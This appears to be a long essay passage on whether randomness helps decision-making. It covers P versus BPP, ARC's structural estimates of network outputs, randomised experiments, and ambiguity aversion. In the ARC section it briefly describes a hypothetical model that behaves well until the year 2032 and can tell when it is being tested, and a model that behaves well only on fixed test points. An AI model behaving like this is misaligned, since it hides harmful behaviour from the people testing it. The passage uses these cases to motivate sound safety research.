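P = BPP would not make the deterministic program better than the randomised one. Trying a million seeds takes about a million times as long as running the program once, and even a polynomial slowdown can make a program impractical. For years, there were fast randomised methods for testing whether a number is prime, but no known feasible deterministic one. One commenter noted in 2008 that a deterministic method had since appeared but was unusable in practice.

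Equality would also not support Yudkowsky's explanation of why deterministic methods should win. He recommends learning how the environment departs from randomness and exploiting it, and some recent attempts to replace sampling take this approach. A program that tries every seed uses no such knowledge of its inputs. It works because the generator's output resembles coin tosses closely enough that no input can make most of the seeds fail. Jaynes's deterministic alternative was supposed to require more thinking, but the extra work here is running the same program once for each seed.

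Aaronson would have to accept that randomness saves at most a polynomial factor on such problems. His string problem would be unaffected, because the proofs of the limits of 251 and about 3.5 reads do not depend on whether P equals BPP.

The Bayesian theorem would still be true if P and BPP turned out to differ. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 bits, and repeating a randomised program can reduce its chance of error on each of them to less than 1 in 2¹⁰¹. The average number of inputs on which a random sequence of bits fails is then less than one half, so at least one sequence fails on none. A program with that sequence built in needs no random bits and is right on every input of that length. But if P and BPP differ, for some problems no polynomial-time program can find these sequences for every input length. A good deterministic method would exist for each length, but an agent with limited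 time to think would have no general way to find it.

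## Replacing random sampling by structural estimates

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, are trying to replace random sampling with knowledge, as Yudkowsky recommended. They want to estimate a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its structure instead of running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the plan and cites "Worse Than Random" for a similar point.

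### Failures too rare to sample

ARC aims to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that infers the current year from every input and behaves well unless the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on old newspaper articles, but an intelligent model may detect other inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested.

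Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs on one input in ten billion, a billion random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Such a failure can still matter, because it may become common when circumstances change. In Hilton's example, every genuine input would trigger the failure in 2032.

ARC would like to train models against an estimate of this probability. One program would search for distributions of inputs that make a catastrophe more likely, while training adjusts the model to reduce that likelihood. The search might randomise details such as the president's name so that a few of the resulting articles are convincing, without having to find a specific input that fools the model. If three neurons check three such details and the model misbehaves only when all three are active, an estimator could detect the danger even if the misbehaviour never occurred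 in a sample.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs per condition, or 3 million in total.

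The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its methods against ordinary sampling. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. This holds for every network.

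Let M(θ, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ on input x. A first version of ARC's *matching sampling principle* claims that every type of network has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
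2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(θ, x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(θ, x)], where the average and variance are over random x.
3. G is "mechanistic".

The explanation doesn't need to make sense to a person, because only an algorithm has to read it. It can be as large and obscure as the network.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the average that G is supposed to estimate. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, the *context*, which is drawn at random and on which π may not depend. Condition 2 becomes

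E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(θ, c, x)]].

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, too many for a short explanation to list, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them. ARC does not require accuracy in every context, because c might encode a complicated program that π can't describe.

Sampling already meets the other two conditions on average, so the claim depends mostly on condition 3, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a working rule, never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a program's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. A sampler estimates the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ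 unless the explanation provides a reason to expect more 1s.

The same post allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which inputs to check. ARC's rule therefore forbids a kind of inference, not the use of randomness, so proving the principle would not by itself show that randomness is unnecessary.

ARC argues that a suitable explanation should exist because, when a prediction is off by too much to be chance, the error must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 random inputs would reveal. The calculation may have missed, for example, that two parts of the circuit share an input. If it treats "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" as independent, it will put the chance that both are true at 1/16, when it is really 1/8.

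Another possibility is that only ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations. If the estimator has time for only 512 checks, sampling has an expected squared error of about 1/2,048. Checking 512 different combinations and guessing one half for the rest reduces this to about 1/8,192. The gain is modest because the remaining combinations have no structure to exploit, so ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

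The argument relies on an unproven claim that ARC calls the no-coincidence principle: any behaviour that looks wildly unlikely on a rough calculation has a structural reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a class of neural networks with nearly independent outputs as a test case for a formal version of the principle.

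### Results for random problems

ARC began with random half-spaces. Given k random directions, the task is to estimate the chance that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. ARC's method adds one condition at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the result. According to *Competing with sampling*, the method competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC has extended it to other averages of random products, including the chance that a random logical formula is true.

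The best-documented result concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple function to every number. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

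In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve and a similar calculation works at every layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) correct for departures from a bell curve by tracking quantities called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method carries all cumulants up to some order K from one layer to the next.

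Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of n. The proof requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and the activation function to be a polynomial. They believe the result extends to ReLU, but so far they have only measurements to support this.

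The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on ReLU networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its best methods had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling was more accurate once K reached 4. Counting operations also overstates the methods' practical advantage, since the paper acknowledges that its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

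The results for rare events are more relevant to ARC's purpose. With a budget equal to 5,695 random runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event less likely than 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

Sampling's guarantee holds for every network, while the theorem of Wu and colleagues holds on average over networks whose weights are drawn from a known distribution. In Bayesian terms, the estimator has a correct prior over networks. The Bayesian theorem already implies that some deterministic method is then at least as good as sampling. Wu and colleagues provide a specific method, which needs less computation than sampling when the network is wide enough.

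### Trained networks

Training changes the weights in ways that a prior over random networks does not account for. High-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important, and the method does not identify which ones to track. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. The explanation would store coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and the estimator would have to sum an infinite series of terms built from them. ARC does not yet have a fast enough way to do this in general.

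Structural estimates are hard to match to sampling's performance even on tiny trained networks. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center describes a collection of small models and says that matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

Hilton and his colleagues had earlier tried simpler methods on small language models with one to four layers. Each method could use about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of an output that occurs between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. A method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but *importance sampling* did better still. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then weights them to correct for the change. An input that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution, for example, counts for a thousandth as much. The best method in these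 tests thus used knowledge to decide where to sample but still drew inputs at random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest with AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions, on ARC's problem of estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks with a limited number of operations. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

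This expectation failed in Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which has a deadline of 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep so that methods based on cumulants would be more competitive. Phase 1 does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when a network is wide enough for its depth, but it shows that 32 layers can be too many at a width of 256.

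However, some successful variations used fixed inputs instead of independent random ones. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey compiled with the help of a language model, describes several entries that used a set of points spread very evenly around a sphere. In one team's comparison, independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of such a set. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that combined a fixed set with faster arithmetic and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling baseline. These figures come from the public test networks, before AIcrowd had finished checking entries on new ones.

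Even spacing avoids repetition, as trying a lock's combinations in order does, whereas random points sometimes fall close together and give much the same information. Yudkowsky would expect independent draws to do worse here, but the better method used knowledge of the inputs and of typical random networks, and a competitor could choose the points without looking at the weights of the particular network. The best new mechanistic estimator in the survey did use those weights, and its squared error was 7.94 times that of the fixed points.

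A fixed list of test points would be a poor way to look for hidden catastrophes, because a model trained to behave well on exactly those points could do anything elsewhere. One team combined random sampling with a structural estimate of the first nine layers, which it used to correct the sampled average. This reduced the final squared error by 17.6%.

### Finding the explanation

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that an explanation exists. To make it useful, ARC proposes a stronger version in which a second program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in time comparable to that of the training. If the two took equally long, the cost of training would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

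Inspecting only the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an estimator without an explanation would have no structure to use. Watching the training might reveal the structure before it becomes hidden in the weights, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

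The inputs are a further difficulty, since no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. The same post allows sampling to learn about the inputs. ARC treats only the model as a possible adversary, because training may have shaped its parameters to fool its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a sequence of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. The posts predate much of the work on matching sampling, so they do not address parts of the programme that ARC now considers central.

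### Knowledge, noise and opponents

If ARC's methods came to match sampling on trained networks, they would be an impressive new example of Jaynes's maxim that more thinking can replace random draws. The thinking here would consist of building an explanation of the network, which would take about as long as training it. P versus BPP would remain open, because the principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts and lets the estimator make random draws.

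Even if structural estimates replaced random sampling, the goalkeeper would still have a reason to toss a coin. A kicker's choice can depend on what the kicker expects the keeper to do, whereas a network's average output does not depend on how anyone estimates it. Better analysis of programs could even make private random draws more valuable in games, because deterministic players such as Gibbard's robots would become easier to predict.

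## Acting without a trusted prior

The Alignment Research Center's estimator can compete with sampling on random networks because its designers know how the weights are distributed. Most agents know less about what they face. In his 2014 essay on the power of noise, Steinhardt accepts the proof that an agent with a prior never gains from randomising, but he disputes that an agent should always reason from a prior. He thinks the disagreement over randomness is really about Bayesianism, and he wants people to keep several ways of reasoning and use whichever suits the problem.

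### Games, trades and software

A player who is clearly losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random. Yudkowsky described the adversary in worst-case proofs as a superintelligence. Steinhardt answers that the opponent only has to be better than the player at rock-paper-scissors, and that such opponents are fairly common.

One commenter replied that such an opponent is literally an adversarial superintelligence, because it is hostile and more intelligent than you at this game. Yudkowsky had already made an exception for rock-paper-scissors, so nobody disagreed about how to play it. But a Bayesian would tell the losing player to predict the opponent better, and the player's record is evidence that they can't.

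In Steinhardt's next example, a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The seller would refuse any price the buyer can afford, but they can still agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object. The seller gives up $400 of value on average and receives $450, while the buyer pays $450 for something worth $500 on average, so each expects to gain $50.

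This doesn't contradict the Bayesian theorem. Handing over the object for $450 would create $200 of value, twice as much as the lottery, but the seller would lose $350 and so would refuse. The lottery helps because two people must consent and they can't divide the object. They could also replace the coin with any event that both consider 50% likely. Steinhardt replies that people may not want to reveal their beliefs, or may not trust each other to report them honestly.

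The economist James Miller commented that he had once proposed a similar lottery for lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff knows she would win at least $1 million at trial, the defendant doesn't believe her, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. They could toss a coin and settle for $1 million if it landed heads. If it landed tails, they would go to trial, and she would pay a large penalty if she won less than that amount. Miller published the idea in 1997, but litigants have not taken it up. When he asked the judge Richard Posner whether he would use lotteries in court, Posner said it would get him impeached.

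The argument about software is that requirements on the distribution of inputs are hard for programmers to meet. Suppose program A calls B, B calls C, and C is fast only if its inputs follow a certain distribution. B's programmer then has to impose a similar requirement on A's programmer. Nobody can check the requirement by looking at a single input, and if 5% of all inputs must be 0000, every new call in one part of the system affects which calls are allowed elsewhere. If C instead makes random choices that keep it fast on average for every input, its callers can ignore the distribution.

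A commenter objected that a randomised program also has a distributional requirement, since its random bits must be random. Steinhardt replied that the program can generate these bits itself, so its callers need not know about them. Another commenter had never seen software that requires a particular distribution of inputs. Steinhardt took this as support for his view, because it suggests that engineers already consider such designs bad. But his argument is for guarantees that hold for every input, so it supports randomising only where no deterministic program offers an equally good guarantee.

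Steinhardt also credits randomness with many proofs in mathematics. Paul Erdős, for example, proved that graphs with certain properties exist by showing that a random graph has a positive chance of having them. This is weaker support for randomised choice, because the chance is the proportion of all graphs that have the property, and the proof doesn't require anyone to choose a graph at random.

### Experiments and unknown causes

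Steinhardt's most important example involves no opponent. A researcher wants to know whether a job-training programme raises earnings. If the keenest applicants get the places, they may earn more later because of their keenness rather than the training. Keenness is a *confounder*, something other than the treatment that affects the outcome and differs between the groups. The researcher can balance the groups for age and education, but not for traits that nobody has recorded or thought of. Icard quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that the uncontrolled causes in an experiment are "always strictly innumerable". If the researcher assigns the places by lot, the assignment does not depend on any of these causes.

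Drawing lots doesn't ensure that the groups are alike. Suppose half of ten applicants have a hidden trait and the researcher draws five for training. There is a 21% chance that one group will contain at least four of the five people with the trait. Larger samples make such imbalances rare. If 500 of 1,000 applicants have the trait and the researcher trains 500, the trained group will contain between 235 and 265 people with the trait about 95% of the time.

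An assignment rule that looks harmless can bias a study at any sample size. Phil Goetz, another commenter, imagined a researcher in Tonawanda, New York, who wants to know whether licorice causes left-handedness and sends some to every second address on a list. Odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the street, so the licorice all goes to one side. Because of the strong west wind, every screen door is hinged on the west, so people on one side of the street open their doors with the left hand and people on the other side with the right. After ten years, the researcher finds more left-handers among the people who got licorice.

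Bayesians since Savage have objected that an assignment of treatments is a choice like any other, so a random assignment can't be strictly better than the best fixed one. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, works through an example with four people whose scores before the experiment are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each person's outcome is their score, plus 1 if they get the treatment, plus noise with a variance of 1. The experimenter estimates the effect of the treatment by subtracting the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's. Here is the expected squared error if the experimenter chooses at random among the permitted splits:

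| Permitted splits | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Any with at least one person in each group | 3.2 |
| Any with two people in each group | 2.7 |
| One treated person from each of the pairs 0–1 and 2–3 | 1.5 |
| Treat the middle two or the outer two | 1.0 |

Treating the people who scored 0 and 1 would make the treatment look 2 points worse than it is, because they started lower. If the experimenter treats the middle two or the outer two, both groups average 1.5 and this error disappears. Every restriction in the table removes some bad splits and lowers the average error. The two splits in the last row are equally good, so Kasy sees no harm in choosing between them by coin toss. He compares further randomising to adding noise to an estimate, which never makes it more accurate.

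Kasy also argues that sound causal inference requires a controlled trial but not a randomised one. If the experimenter assigns treatments using only the recorded traits, then among people with the same recorded traits, treatment is unconnected with anything else about them. This is true, but the experimenter still needs to know how the recorded traits affect the outcome. The researcher in Tonawanda, for example, had everyone's address but didn't suspect that it affected the outcome.

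A missing trait can also reverse Kasy's ranking. Suppose two of his four people have an unrecorded trait that adds 4 to their outcomes. If they are the middle two, his preferred splits have an expected squared error of 17, compared with 8 for a random choice among all six equal splits. If each method instead faces the pair that is worst for it, the error is 17 for Kasy's splits and 13.3 for the random choice. But if every pair is equally likely to have the trait, Kasy's splits have the lower average error, 6.3 compared with 8. An experimenter should therefore follow Kasy if they are willing to treat all pairs as equally likely, and otherwise has a reason to randomise more widely.

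In practice, experimenters can use a prior and still randomise. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay gave the example of I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial in which researchers use the results so far to estimate which treatment suits which kind of patient. Each new patient has a higher chance of getting a treatment that looks promising for them, but the assignment is still random.

### Convincing a sceptic

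Icard reports a distinction that Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld drew in 1990 between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A researcher who experiments to learn wants to draw the best conclusion for themselves, while one who experiments to prove has to convince someone else, such as a drug regulator, who will see the design and may reject it if it is not randomised. Icard points out that the regulator's verdict therefore depends on the researcher's choice of design, which violates an assumption of the Bayesian theorem. A Bayesian researcher would randomise just to avoid rejection, but this does not explain why a regulator should insist on randomisation.

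Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, answer it with a model. An experimenter tries a treatment on N people and must then choose a policy, to treat everyone or no one. She has her own prior, but she also has to satisfy an audience whose members hold different priors. She scores a design as

λ × (expected payoff under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected payoff under any prior in the audience).

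A random assignment can be strictly better than every fixed one only because members of the audience disagree. If they all hold the same prior, her score is the expected payoff under a blend of that prior and her own, so some fixed assignment is at least as good as any random one. The same is true if λ is 1, because she then ignores the audience.

Suppose an experimenter announces in advance which half of the people she will treat. A sceptic may believe that the treatment either always works on the other half or never does, with equal odds, and that all other success rates are 50%. The experiment gives the sceptic no evidence about which is true, so the sceptic expects any policy she chooses to succeed half the time. Someone who knew the truth would treat everyone if the treatment works on the other half, for a success rate of 75%, and otherwise treat no one, for a rate of 50%. The average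 is 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than the sceptic expects from the fixed design. If she instead chooses the treated people at random, about half of those the sceptic worries about will get the treatment, and their results will show whether it works on them.

In general, let ξ be the least that any fixed design costs the sceptic it serves worst. Every fixed design then falls short of the best possible score by at least (1 − λ)ξ, however many people take part. In a standard randomised trial, the experimenter treats a random half and adopts whichever policy had better results. This falls short by at most 1/√N under every prior. Randomising is therefore certain to be better once

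N > 1 / ((1 − λ)²ξ²).

With ξ at one-eighth, the threshold is 256 people if the audience has half the weight in her score, and 6,400 if it has a tenth. These figures are upper limits, so randomising may become worthwhile with fewer people. But a fixed design is usually best if the sample is small and the audience has little weight.

Banerjee and colleagues find this pattern in real experiments. Researchers usually test the safety of a new drug on a few healthy volunteers without randomising, but they randomise the larger trials that regulators will judge. Online firms also randomise their tests of advertisements, although they have nobody else to convince. This fits the model because the firms have very large samples and the audience can also stand for an experimenter's own doubts.

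The result depends on holding ξ constant as the sample grows, so there is always a sceptic who worries about people the experimenter has left out. If people came in a few known types, a large fixed experiment could remove this worry by trying both policies on every type. The model is most convincing where people differ in ways nobody can list, as Fisher thought they always do.

Kasy also considers the worst case and still finds no benefit in randomising. Banerjee and colleagues trace the difference to the order of moves. In Kasy's version, nature sees the outcome of the draw before choosing the state of the world, whereas in theirs nature chooses first. Their order seems right for hidden traits, which people have before the researcher draws lots. But Banerjee and colleagues concede that someone in the audience may find fault with the groups after seeing them. People with different priors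 can agree more easily to hold a draw than to accept its result.

Many experimenters compromise by drawing several assignments and using the one with the best balance. If they choose the best of K draws, the trial falls short by at most 2√(ln K / N) under every prior. For 1,000 people and 100 draws, the limit is 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a single draw, but the chosen assignment is more than 99% likely to be among the best-balanced 5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest at most 100 draws, or N if that is smaller. With around 2ᴺ draws, the experimenter would almost surely get the same few assignments every time, and the protection would disappear. A World Bank blog post raises the question of whether Kasy's proposal, and a similar one by Bertsimas, Johnson and Kallus, are a return to this practice.

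### When simple inputs are likely

Peter de Blanc, in a comment under *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, suggested that a random draw could help even an agent that has a prior and no opponent. His example was quicksort, which slows down on lists that are already sorted. He noted that a very general prior would predict that such lists are common.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can output the numbers from one to a million in order, but most other orderings of those numbers need a program about as long as the list itself. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that an agent with no other information should give each string a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so each bit cut from the shortest program doubles the probability. Computer scientists call this prior the *universal distribution*.

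Now consider the phrase "the input of length n on which this program is slowest". It is a short description of one particular input, even if nobody knows what that input is. A computer could find it by running the program on every input of length n and keeping the slowest. Let c be the number of bits needed to write this instruction down, apart from n itself. Then c depends on the program but not on n, so among inputs of length n, the slowest has a probability of at least about 2^(−c). If T(n) is the time the program takes on it, then

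2^(−c) T(n) ≤ average time ≤ T(n).

Under the universal distribution, a program's average running time grows at the same rate as its worst-case time as the input length n increases. Li and Vitanyi (1992) prove this in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* for every program that always finishes, and the same holds for memory use. A Bayesian with this prior who cares about average speed must therefore also care about the worst case.

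Quicksort shows how much a few simple inputs can matter. The table assumes that 1% of lists are already sorted and the rest are in random order:

| Items | Comparisons, random order | Comparisons, sorted list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 499,500 | 16,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 million | 500 billion | 5 billion |

For a million items, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% of lists that are already sorted. Picking items at random would bring the average back down to about 25 million.

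The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for programs whose slow inputs take longer to describe. If c is 100, it guarantees only that the average is at least T(n) divided by 2¹⁰⁰, which is no constraint at practical input sizes. Li and Vitanyi note that the average gets closer to the worst case as the description of the slow inputs gets shorter. Sorted lists have close to the shortest possible description.

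Steinhardt applies the same reasoning to errors. Suppose a program of L bits is always right and a rival of M bits sometimes makes a mistake. A computer can run both on one input after another until their answers differ, so the first input the rival gets wrong has a description of about L + M bits and a probability of at least about 2^(−(L + M)). Any rival with a much smaller chance of error must be right on every input. Steinhardt concludes that under this prior, whether deterministic programs can replace randomised ones is still the P versus BPP question.

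However, real inputs may not follow this prior. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, there may be no feasible way to generate inputs with these probabilities. For example, the instruction to find a program's slowest input is short, but following it means trying all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version of the prior that counts only descriptions a computer can expand within a time limit. Sorted lists are still simple by this standard, but an input that can be found only by exhaustive search is not.

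Antunes and Fortnow also show, under an unproved assumption, that if a problem is easy on average for every feasible source of inputs, some program solves it in a time that becomes very long only on inputs whose short descriptions take a long time to expand. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports a similar result that needs no unproved assumption. The case for expecting bad inputs without an opponent is therefore strong for inputs that are both simple and quick to produce, and much weaker for the rest.

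### Where the random bits come from

De Blanc's remedy was to shuffle the list with a long random string before sorting it. Any description of a list that is slow for the new program must also describe the string, so the prior gives every such list a tiny probability. The Bayesian theorem still implies that some fixed shuffle does at least as well on average as a random one. But for long lists, no short program can produce a suitable fixed shuffle, because the slowest list for that shuffle would then have a short description too. The agent would have to store a long patternless string, and the obvious way to get one is to toss coins.

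Another commenter pointed out that ordinary pseudorandom generators start from a seed of 16 to 32 bits. "The slowest list for this program with seed 12,345" is still a short description, so by this criterion no such generator can help.

That is correct about the rate of growth, but it ignores the size of the numbers. A 32-bit seed can lengthen the description of a slow list by 32 bits, which divides its probability by about 4 billion. In the example with a million items, the slow lists would then add about one comparison to the average instead of 5 billion. In a comment on Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky asked for a case without an intelligent opponent in which a decent pseudorandom generator would not be good enough. Another commenter replied that no practical case was known, and that this is why most people expect P to equal BPP.

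Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, extended de Blanc's argument to deterministic programs in general. These programs are usually short, so their worst inputs have short descriptions. Dai saw three ways to respond: randomise, redesign the program so that it has no bad inputs, or show that the bad inputs aren't worth avoiding. Redesigning works for sorting. Merge sort, which is deterministic, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items, which is fewer than quicksort needs on average. Redesigning doesn't work for Aaronson's string with all its ones in one half, because every deterministic program for that problem has a bad input.

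Dai expected Yudkowsky to object that random bits are just more input from the environment, and that an agent has to assume they have no pattern. He answered that randomising allows a division of labour. One sophisticated program can check that a physical source of randomness has no simple pattern, and many simpler programs can then use that source to protect themselves, without anyone analysing each program's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a valid way to save thinking time, though he still preferred to look for patterns. Dai summarised that a program can run into its worst input without any malicious superintelligence before it randomises, but only through such a superintelligence afterwards.

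## Holding many priors at once

An agent that trusts no single prior may still be able to rule out many. Suppose one urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion, and a second contains exactly 50 of each. You choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases. They don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn whose mix they know. Later experimenters found this preference in a substantial fraction of people.

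No single prior can explain preferring the known urn for bets on either colour. If red has probability p in the unknown urn, a bet on red is worth 100p dollars and a bet on black 100(1 − p). These add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and a bet on the known urn is worth only $50. Ellsberg took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Economists call the preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

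Kosoy (2024) shows in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* how a set of priors can explain the preference. Suppose you are sure only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and you value each bet by its worst case. A bet on red and a bet on black are then each worth $30, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50.

### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that you can toss a coin to choose the colour. If you bet on red after heads and on black after tails, your chance of winning is

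½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever the urn contains. Raiffa was a Bayesian, and he meant this as an argument against ambiguity aversion. Anyone with a coin can make the unknown urn as good as the known one, so there is no reason to pay more for the known one.

The argument is stronger if the known urn is slightly worse. Suppose it has 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the unknown urn has 100 balls, each green or yellow. You may bet on white, green or yellow. Many people bet on white, which wins 49% of the time. Choosing between green and yellow by tossing a coin would win 50% of the time.

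Someone who judges bets by the worst case can accept Raiffa's arithmetic and conclude that the coin is worth $20 to them, because it raises the value of betting on the unknown urn from $30 to $50. A Bayesian who thinks red and black are equally likely values a bet on either colour at $50 without the coin. The two still disagree about a ticket that pays only on red, because its owner can't use the coin to choose a colour.

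### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this way of valuing bets into a general theory in 1989. Their agent has a set of priors C and scores a choice δ by its lowest expected utility under any of them:

V(δ) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) U(δ, s).

They derived this rule, *maxmin expected utility*, from axioms about preferences. One of these requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The independence axiom would make the mixture exactly as good.

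If C contains one prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every prior, it is maximin. In the small table from earlier sections, A pays 3 in state 1 and B pays 1 in state 2. Here is what each choice guarantees as the set grows:

| Probability of state 1 | A | B | Best choice, mixed or pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (A) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 (A) |
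| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 (A with probability 1/4) |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (A with probability 1/4) |

A is the better act whenever state 1 has a probability above 1/4. In the first two rows, A is better under every prior in the set, so no mixture can beat it. In the last two rows, B is better under some of the priors, and a mixture protects the agent against both kinds. Randomising can therefore help only if different acts are best under different priors in the set. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues found the same for an experimenter's audience.

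### When the coin lands

The coin is worth $20 only if you value the plan before the toss. Suppose it lands heads, so you hold a bet on red. The proportion of red balls may still be as low as 0.3, so the bet is worth $30 in the worst case. The same is true after tails. Before the toss, you average over the coin's two outcomes and then take the worst prior, whereas afterwards you take the worst prior for the colour you hold. The goalkeeper's guarantee fell for the same reason.

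This makes it hard to carry out the plan. Once the coin has landed, you have no reason to bet on the colour it picked, because the other colour is just as good and another toss looks better than either. You can also lose money. Suppose you turn down $40 to toss the coin and bet, since that plan is worth $50 to you. Whichever way the coin lands, the bet is then worth only $30 to you, so you would sell it to a dealer for $35, which is $5 less than you turned down. If a friend tossed the coin for you and sealed your betting ticket in an envelope, you would pay up to $20 not to open it.

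Economists have modelled the order of the coin toss and the unknown state in several ways. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed in 1996 that an ambiguity-averse agent may be indifferent to the coin if it is modelled as part of the unknown state. The usual framework, due to Anscombe and Aumann, settles the state first and the coin afterwards. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that this order makes no difference under expected utility but excludes some plausible ambiguity-averse choices.

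In other models, the order depends on the agent's beliefs. Saito returned to Raiffa's argument in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), and his 2015 model includes the agent's degree of belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. An agent whose degree of belief is one half values the coin at ½ × $50 + ½ × $30 = $40.

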